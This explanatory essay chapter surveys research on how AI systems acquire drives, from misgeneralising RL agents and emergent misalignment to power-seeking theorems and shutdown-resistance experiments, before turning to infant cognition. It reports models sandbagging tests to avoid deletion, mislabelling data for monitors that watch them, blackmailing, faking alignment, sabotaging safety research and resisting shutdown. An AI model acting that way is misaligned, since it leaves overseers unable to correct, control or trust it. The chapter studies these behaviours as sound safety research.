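Another maze experiment shows that the intended goal may itself be unclear. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line during training, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference came from the agent's inductive bias.

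The agent that hoards keys is a different case, because keys were useful in training. It moved through a maze containing keys and chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up a key. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, the most it could open was

$$\min(k, c)$$

In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions, so that with ten keys and five chests, for example, only five keys were useful. The agent still detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

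The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it got to open chests. The keys had been a means to the reward, and the agent kept collecting them when extra keys no longer brought any reward.

Shah and colleagues found a more worrying case in an agent built by others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, gaining reward for a correct visit and losing it for a wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following despite the penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

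This agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information needed to detect the problem. Its builders rewarded it only for visiting the right spheres, not for following its partner. But they also trained it to predict where its partner was, which probably made following easier to learn.

Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck, which would have lost it very little reward. It did much worse with the bad guide because it was still good at reaching the spheres.

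### What more varied training changes

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the version that Shah and colleagues built, training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent look for coins throughout the level.

However, the original levels already varied in layout, enemies and obstacles, which didn't help because the coin's position never changed. In the maze, moving the cheese around a small area near the corner wasn't enough either. The mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

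The length of training episodes can also affect which drives an agent learns. Shah and colleagues built a small world in which an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters nearby, so it learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had experienced some time without monsters, didn't do this.

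In each case, the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had designed the failure or had already seen it. A robot that practised washing only very muddy cars might learn to use up all the soap, and its developers might not think of testing it on a car that was nearly clean. Shah and colleagues point out that they built many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

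### From car advice to bank robbery

Language models can also acquire tendencies from examples that seem to have nothing to do with them. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it about unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

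*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model in the original study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In a control, they presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Bad code alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause it, and what the examples imply about whoever is writing the code also matters.

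*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance also produces it. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

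The leading explanation is that the model adopts a character. A model that learns to predict text has to predict what many kinds of people would write, including liars and villains. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. If fine-tuning then requires answers that a helpful assistant wouldn't give, one way to reduce the loss is to shift towards a character who would give them. The model would then also express that character's other views, such as opinions about dictators.

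This can be put as a calculation about odds. Let $M$ be a malicious character, $H$ a helpful one and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the training examples. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(H \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid M)}{P(x_i \mid H)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of the writer being a malicious character rather than a helpful assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and that the malicious character is twice as likely to write each piece of flawed code. After ten examples, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. If the code is for a security course, the helpful assistant is about as likely to write it, so the odds barely move. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but the comparison shows why a few thousand examples about one subject could change answers about all the others.

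Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after fine-tuning, then tested which of them could change the model's behaviour. The most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

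They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding reasoning models for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a full written answer, so the models probably supplied most of the character themselves. One of these models sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

Nadaf looked for such a character in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in internal activity came from the descriptions. Nadaf found that much of this difference was shared across four unrelated topics.

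Blocking the shared pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, so the pattern may represent more than a character. The result of the security-course control also did not replicate in Nadaf's model, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the course version and 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary version.

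The material for the character seems to come from the original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated such features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers with the same content did. One possible reason is that training on answers makes the model speak as a villain instead of describing one.

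In terms of the five grades of teaching, the fine-tuning demonstrated flawed code, and villains were present in the original data without being singled out. Nobody demonstrated or rewarded hostility in answers about other subjects. The model itself connected flawed code with hostility, using a concept of character it had formed while learning to predict text.

### When learned cheating spreads

Flawed code and deliberately bad advice are artificial training data. Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without solving it, is a more realistic source of the problem because models often do it on programming tasks.

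In late 2025, Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat would affect a model's other behaviour. Its researchers gave a model hints about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat routinely, and it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. These included sabotaging safety research, framing colleagues and pretending to share its developers' aims, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

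According to The Decoder's headline, strict instructions not to cheat made the spread worse. This fits the explanation that the model adopts a character. If it cheats after being told not to, it is behaving like someone who defies instructions, but it can cheat with permission and still be a cooperative assistant.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models that cheated scored about as well on alignment as those that never had. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether training a model on documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour would give the same protection. The model came to express this belief and defended it in debates, but learning to cheat still led to broader misalignment. A model's statements about cheating are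 therefore weak evidence of how learning to cheat will change it.

The spread isn't always so broad. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but it gave no misaligned answers to their main set of questions, so those questions alone would not have revealed the change. Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* similarly reports that ordinary behavioural tests hardly revealed the misalignment of a model trained to cheat.

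These results complicate Turner's picture, because a language model can represent the scoring process and act on that knowledge. After a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the company's agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how they were scored. Knowing how a test is scored helps in passing it, so this motive doesn't show that the agents valued a high score for its own sake. Turner's test would require a situation in which the agents could either get the score or finish the task, but not both.

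### A liking for owls, learned from numbers

A model can also pick up a preference from data that contain no readable trace of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a liking for some animal, for example with a prompt that says it loves owls.
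2. The teacher writes thousands of sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to the animal.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, is fine-tuned on the numbers that remain.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than it did before, although it has only seen numbers.

A small example shows how a student model could pick up a liking for owls from a teacher model's numbers. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and raising one weight, $w$, by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score for the number 7 and 0.3 to the score for the word "owl". Somebody trains the teacher to like owls, which raises its $w$ by 0.1, so the teacher also writes 7 slightly more often. A student that learns to match the teacher's numbers will raise its own $w$ by 0.1, and its score for "owl" will go up by 0.3. In a model that started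 from different weights, $w$ might affect the score for 7 but not the score for "owl".

The same reasoning works for a whole network, as long as the changes are small. Let $d$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let $J_x$ describe how the outputs for input $x$ respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J_x d$. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

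$$\Delta = \eta \sum_x J_x^\top J_x\, d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \Delta = \eta \sum_x \lVert J_x d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. The proof relies on both models having the same $J_x$, which is why they need to share a starting point. The proof doesn't establish how strong the student's preference for owls will be.

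Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) checked this condition more thoroughly with small Pythia models. They also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how often a student favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability in those cases.

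| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually much weaker without one. Tang and colleagues even found some transfer between two model families with different designs.

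It is less clear how the numbers carry the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in frequency. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

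The numbers never mentioned owls, but they contained a trace of the teacher model's preference for them, which mainly models closely related to the teacher could pick up. Whether a trait is present in training data therefore depends partly on which model is learning from it. Removing every mention of a trait from a model's output doesn't guarantee that a model trained on that output won't acquire it.

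### Habits, roles and drives

Someone could accept all of these results and still deny that any of them involves a drive. The CoinRun agent may only have a habit of running right, and the misaligned language models may only be imitating a character.

A drive, as defined earlier, is a lasting tendency to bring about some outcome across varied situations. Shah and colleagues define a goal similarly, without requiring a desire or an internal representation of the goal. A habit is a fixed response to a cue. Drives and habits produce different behavior when the usual response no longer leads to the usual outcome.

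CoinRun is a poor test of this, because an agent can reach the right-hand end mostly by pressing the same key. The mouse is a better test, because the mazes differed and no fixed series of moves would have taken it to the same corner in each one. The agent that collected keys also had to find them in new mazes. These agents seem to have drives in the sense used here, but very limited ones, since each agent's "varied situations" all come from a single small game.

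Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the distinction mathematical. They calculated how probable a path would be if it came from an agent heading for some goal, and how probable it would be if it came from a "device" that reacts to whatever is in front of it. For a path that led to the place where the goal used to be, the ratio was

$$\frac{p_{\text{agent}}}{p_{\text{device}}} = \frac{e^{-14.1}}{e^{-30}} \approx 8 \text{ million}$$

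When a path wandered at random after an unfamiliar start, the device explanation was about 20 times more probable. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves in a simple grid, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger worlds.

The objection that the model is only playing a role is harder to answer. An actor who plays a thief stops when the play ends, but nobody asked the model trained on bad car advice to play a villain, and it gave villainous answers on many subjects. The definition also allows a drive to have any origin, so it doesn't matter that the character came from stories. A model that sabotages its developers' work because it has adopted the character of a saboteur does the same harm as one that sabotages it for another reason. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data may also damage the model's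 handling of characters in general, in which case "playing a part" would describe only some of the change.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what the models do, because a model that recommends robbing a bank hasn't tried to rob one. The original misaligned model also answered acceptably 94% of the time on the set of 48 questions, which is more often than one would expect if it consistently pursued harm. Anthropic's cheating model provides better evidence of a drive, because some of its misconduct consisted of actions such as sabotage. But those actions are alike in character more than in outcome. To show a drive, researchers would need to find one result that the model keeps working towards, even after its first attempt fails.

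These tendencies can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced it to 0.5%. This suggests that the earlier fine-tuning had mostly changed which character the model used, and that the helpful one was still available. It doesn't prove that there was no drive, since more training could presumably have changed the mouse's behaviour too.

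The liking for owls is the weakest example of a drive. It can last, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait that reaches the first student in a chain of models fades only slowly in later ones. But it may not be a liking at all, because the usual experiments can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept that the teacher favoured, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out. Students can also acquire the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher with a favourite colour sometimes makes its student favour a related one.

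Using a teacher that disliked owls would help show whether the numbers transmit only the concept of owls or also the teacher's attitude toward them. If the student started naming owls as its favourite animal, the numbers would have transmitted only the concept. If the student came to dislike owls too, researchers could then give it a task such as choosing pictures for a calendar and see whether it left owls out.

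## Whether any capable system comes to seek survival and resources

The key collecting, the hostile advice and the liking for owls each came from particular rewards or examples. According to an older argument, some tendencies will appear in almost any capable system, whatever its training, because they help with almost any goal.

Suppose a household robot's goal is to clean a car. If somebody switches it off halfway through, or changes its goal to mowing the lawn, the car won't get clean. The robot is also more likely to finish if it has plenty of water and a full battery. Much the same is true of a robot that makes coffee. Staying in operation, keeping its goal and gaining resources are therefore instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help it reach other goals.

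Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources even if their goals seemed harmless. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, added that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself bring goals that people like. The argument runs roughly as follows:

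1. The system has a goal and chooses actions that make reaching it more likely.
2. For almost any goal, success is more likely if the system keeps running, keeps the goal and has more resources.
3. A capable system can work this out.
4. So a capable system with almost any goal will tend to stay in operation, protect its goal and gain resources, unless something counteracts these tendencies.

Omohundro calls the tendencies to seek survival and resources "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a system that accepts shutdown because its developers trained it to is not a counterexample. The claim that almost any goal leads to these drives also has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goal of using as few resources as possible.

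Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a system may not pursue everything that would help it. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that fears of AI taking over the world require the much stronger conclusion that systems will seek power even if doing so permanently disempowers humanity.

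### Counting the ways to prefer staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem. In a small example, an agent can either switch off permanently or enter a hallway with exits to three end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it picks. Each of the four end states, including shutdown, has a reward, and only the long-run reward matters.

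If the four rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest one. The best end state therefore lies beyond the hallway three times in four. With $n$ end states beyond the hallway, the probability is

$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

so with 99 of them it would be 99%.

The theorem holds even if rewards aren't drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in $4! = 24$ ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In general, if the long-run outcomes open to one choice include a copy of those open to another, at least as many assignments favour the first choice as the second.

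Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in state $s$ as how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to later rewards. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 after shutdown, where the agent has no choices left. In the hallway it is 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws.

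The result also requires the agent to look ahead. If $\gamma$ is zero, the agent compares only the immediate rewards for shutdown and for standing in the hallway, and each is equally likely to be higher.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can observe them, and that its policy gets the most reward possible. It also gives equal weight to every way of assigning rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some assignments are more likely than others.

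Training doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, and Turner himself later argued that it doesn't even guarantee a policy that pursues the reward. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how trained systems behave.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that changing a system's settings, such as its reward, can redirect the system from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. In the example with four end states, this again gives a ratio of at least three to one in favour of staying on.

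However, the condition is broad enough to cover an agent that picks its end state at random. That agent also avoids shutdown three times in four, but it has no drive to survive, because it wouldn't do anything to get around an obstacle. The theorem can therefore predict that a system will avoid shutdown without showing that it has a drive to survive.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023) studied a case closer to trained systems by considering all the goals that fit an agent's training equally well. In CoinRun, for example, "reach the coin" and "go right" both fit the training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramár argued that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The same paper calls it an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

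Thorstad objects to the theorem's counting of states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large sealed network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine of the twelve end states, the best end state would be there three times in four, and the theorem would imply that the agent tends to retire there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to remove the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is weak evidence of what the agent will do.

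This is a serious problem for the theorem, because the number of states depends partly on how we describe the world. Thorstad also points out that having many possible crimes to choose from doesn't make a person likely to commit one. But his objection is weaker against Omohundro's argument, which doesn't rely on counting. The car-washing robot has a reason to stay on because its particular goal requires it.

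### Horns, orangutans and coffee

Many researchers think this argument wrongly attributes animal drives to machines. In a 2019 article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar case.

On this view, animals try to survive because those that didn't try left fewer descendants, and some try to dominate because they compete within a group. Intelligence serves whatever drives an animal already has. LeCun's example is the orangutan, which is clever but largely solitary and doesn't try to dominate in this way.

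The way language models are trained strengthens the objection. A model that is indifferent to being switched off predicts the next word just as well as one that isn't, so prediction alone doesn't favour a survival drive. But training can sometimes select for self-protection, as evolution does. The agent that hoarded shields learned to protect itself because it lost points to monsters, and an agent that loses its reward whenever someone interrupts a long task is under similar pressure.

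*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies to LeCun and Zador that self-protection needs neither evolution nor emotion. Russell imagines a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, but the robot has a button that disables that person. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is off, so its best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

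LeCun answered that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once the coffee arrives, and that designers would have to be extraordinarily foolish to leave out safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes. If the coffee is worth 1, the chance of being switched off is $p$ and the penalty for pressing the button is $c$, then

$$V_{\text{press}} = 1 - c, \qquad V_{\text{leave}} = 1 - p$$

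Without a penalty for pressing the button, pressing it is better whenever the chance $p$ of being switched off is above zero. If $p$ is 1%, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to make leaving the button alone better.

A penalty only covers what the designers thought of, though. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of harming anyone, and Russell replied that people would want to prevent that too. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, Russell took this as proof that clever companies do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed that people can correct objectives when problems appear. LeCun also proposed building other machines to stop any that went wrong.

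The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the two sides mainly disagreed about how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could fix such problems, but that Russell was not. LeCun hardly disputed the reasoning about the coffee, and in his first answer he granted that the robot has a reason to stay on until it has finished. Russell's example shows that self-protection can arise without evolution, but this kind is narrower than an animal's and easier to outweigh.

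Russell's preferred remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want. In 2017, he and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with two colleagues, analysed this as a game about an off switch. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee, in which case fetching it is worth 10, and a 40% chance that the owner doesn't, in which case fetching it is worth −10. Fetching the coffee regardless is worth $6 - 4 = 2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows whether they want coffee, letting them decide is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average, because they will stop the robot when they don't want it. The robot then has a reason to keep the switch working. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of its goal, and it weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

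### Why a language model might resist

Since 2025, several groups have given language models control of software tools and then told them they would be shut down, replaced or restricted. Some models acted to prevent the change. This alone doesn't show they have a survival drive, because several other explanations predict the same behaviour.

| Explanation | What should reduce the resistance | What should make little difference |
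|---|---|---|
| The instructions favoured the task | Saying clearly that shutdown comes first | Threatening to delete the model |
| The model imitates stories about AI | Training it on different text about AI | Whether staying on helps with the task |
| Staying on is a means to finish the task | Waiting until the task is done, or offering another way to finish it | Whether the shutdown affects the model or a tool it needs |
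| The model protects itself for its own sake | Reducing what it stands to lose | Whether the task is done |

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined a well-known experiment in which the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. Some models interfered with the shutdown, even after being told to allow it.

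In DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of runs that included such an instruction. In the other 16%, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing its task or saving its work. When DeepMind made clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when told that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after the maths problems, as LeCun's first answer would predict. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved the same way.

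With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that exact situation is probably below 0.3%. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models. But it is less general than it looks, because when Palisade tried to make its own instructions clearer, the resistance decreased but did not stop.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the models behaved as they did because the instructions were unclear or because it helped them reach a goal. One commenter argued that the models had recognised that shutdown would stop them from finishing but gave more weight to explicit instructions. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to keep the rules clear and vary how useful it is to break them.

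*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computer jobs. Each job offered a shortcut, such as keeping a machine running past its planned shutdown or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs.

Models took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved route worked and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. In another comparison, where the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it did not help with the task. Threatening the model's existence when the task was already critical made almost no difference.

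These results favour the means-to-an-end explanation over both story imitation and self-protection for its own sake. But many of the shortcuts had nothing to do with survival, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the approved route was blocked in one job, GPT-5.5 reported that it was short of budget and left the work unfinished.

### Testing the influence of stories

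*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the imitation explanation by training language models on different text about AI. The models then answered questions by choosing between two actions. One of the actions, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was misaligned but useful for many goals. The table shows how often each model chose it.

| Training text | Questions matched to the extra documents | Other questions |
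|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is weak evidence that ordinary text teaches models to resist shutdown. The fall to 9% and 6% is much better evidence that text about AI can influence these choices. The fall is especially striking on the other questions, because the team wrote no documents about them.

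The effect of the well-behaved examples survived further training as an assistant, but the effect of the bad examples did not. After that training, the model that had seen the bad examples was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues measured only what small models chose in written answers, not what they did with tools.

Another result is some evidence against the idea that models are simply acting out a story. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. One might expect a model playing a villain for an audience to do the opposite. However, the researchers didn't control which runs fell into each group, and a model that recognises a safety test may behave well to pass it.

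### Whom the resistance protects

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the Claude Opus 4 figures and ran a much broader test, giving 15 models 142 scenarios in which a simulated person left the model to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. The models resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those runs the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

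That definition of resistance is broad enough to include protesting before complying and handing the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back, which may sometimes be sensible. The models resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, in 69% of runs, while shutdown ranked near the middle of the kinds of decision tested. That fits the prediction about resources, although some kinds of decision had only two scenarios.

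Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different consequences. In one pair, a model took a short knowledge test. It deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. In another, models labelled transcripts to train a lie detector. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts more often when the detector would monitor the models themselves than when it would monitor another agent or a human employee (21% against 7%).

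Unclear instructions about an unfinished task can't easily explain these differences. Other paired comparisons suggest that the models were protecting the work or other people. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Models also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the model itself (51%). Without that comparison, the 51% would have looked like evidence of a survival drive.

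The threat of deletion mattered here, unlike in the other two studies. When the models faced restriction instead, the share of runs in which resistance blocked the needed outcome fell from 24% to 12%. The share in which a model cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. One possible reason for the difference between studies is that DeepMind had told its models exactly what took priority, whereas these models had to decide.

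In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judges the same upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The performance figures are identical, so a model judging only on performance should give the same verdict both times. Many verdicts changed with the role, especially when the upgrade was less than 2% better. But the replacement's role was to argue for its own installation, so the changes may reflect the model playing its assigned role rather than a drive to survive.

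Even the knowledge test can't settle whether a model protects itself for its own sake. It might instead want to continue its work, or be acting as it expects a threatened AI to act. Yang notes in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that models have also protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. That behavior is hard to explain as a way for models to keep themselves running. Running the paired scenarios on models trained with and without stories about AI would test imitation more directly.

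The differences between models are hard to reconcile with the idea that capability alone produces a survival drive. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in 64% of runs and the newer Gemini 4 Argon in 4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61%, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Omohundro could reply that developers counteracted the tendency in the stronger models. Checking this would require versions of those models from before developers trained them to behave as assistants.

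## How children learn what a car is and come to want to wash one

Researchers can investigate where a model's resistance to shutdown comes from by training the model again with part of the training left out, but they can't do this with a child. A four-year-old who comes out with a sponge when her father starts washing the car has a brain shaped by evolution, and she has also spent four years among people who name things, show her things and praise her. She can't have inherited the concept of a car or the wish to wash one, because cars have existed only since the 1880s, but she may have inherited much of what she needed to acquire both.

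### Solid things that last

A car is a solid object that still exists after it goes into the garage. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have "core knowledge" of solid objects, meaning a few basic expectations that appear very early and guide later learning.

Infants can't answer questions, so the experiments measure how long they look at things. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then put a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the other, it swung all the way over as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. This suggests they expected the hidden box to still be there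 and to block the screen.

In 1992, Spelke and colleagues dropped a ball behind a screen and then raised the screen. Four-month-olds looked longer when the ball lay underneath a shelf that should have stopped it than when it lay on the shelf. They didn't look longer when the ball hung in mid-air, so they seemed to expect solid objects to block each other but not yet to expect unsupported objects to fall.

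Critics have questioned what looking times measure. Infants may simply like watching a full swing because it contains more movement. A four-month-old has also been awake for over 1,000 hours, which is plenty of time to learn.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a network could learn from a similar amount of experience. The network learned from 868 hours of video, or about three months of waking life, recorded by head cameras on young children. It was given one complete frame and a tenth of the patches of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. The complete frame already shows what things look like, so the patches from the later frame are mainly useful for showing how things have moved.

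Nobody labelled objects for the network. To find an object, the researchers shift a single patch of the picture and see what else the network predicts will move. If they shift part of a car's door, for example, it should predict that the wheels will move but the road won't. The network did about as well at this as several systems trained on outlines drawn by people. It also correctly chose the farther of two points more than 90% of the time, and nearly always predicted what would happen next when a hand pushed or lifted something. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the clips only once, in order of the child's age.

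These results are good evidence that a learner doesn't need an innate concept of an object to discover which parts of a scene belong together. They are weaker evidence about Spelke's hidden box, because a network that compares two frames has no memory of what went behind a screen. The children in the videos were also older than Spelke's four-month-olds, ranging from about five months to five years, and many of them could walk around and pick things up. In addition, the researchers wrote the procedures that extract objects and distances from the network's predictions. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have supplied equivalent procedures, while children learn the content from experience.

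### A name after one or two hearings

In *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978), Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett tested how much children learn from hearing a word in passing. They chose "chromium" as a name for olive green and had a nursery teacher use it while setting up for snacks. The teacher pointed out two trays and asked a child to bring "the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Carey and Bartlett wanted to avoid any sign that the children were supposed to be learning.

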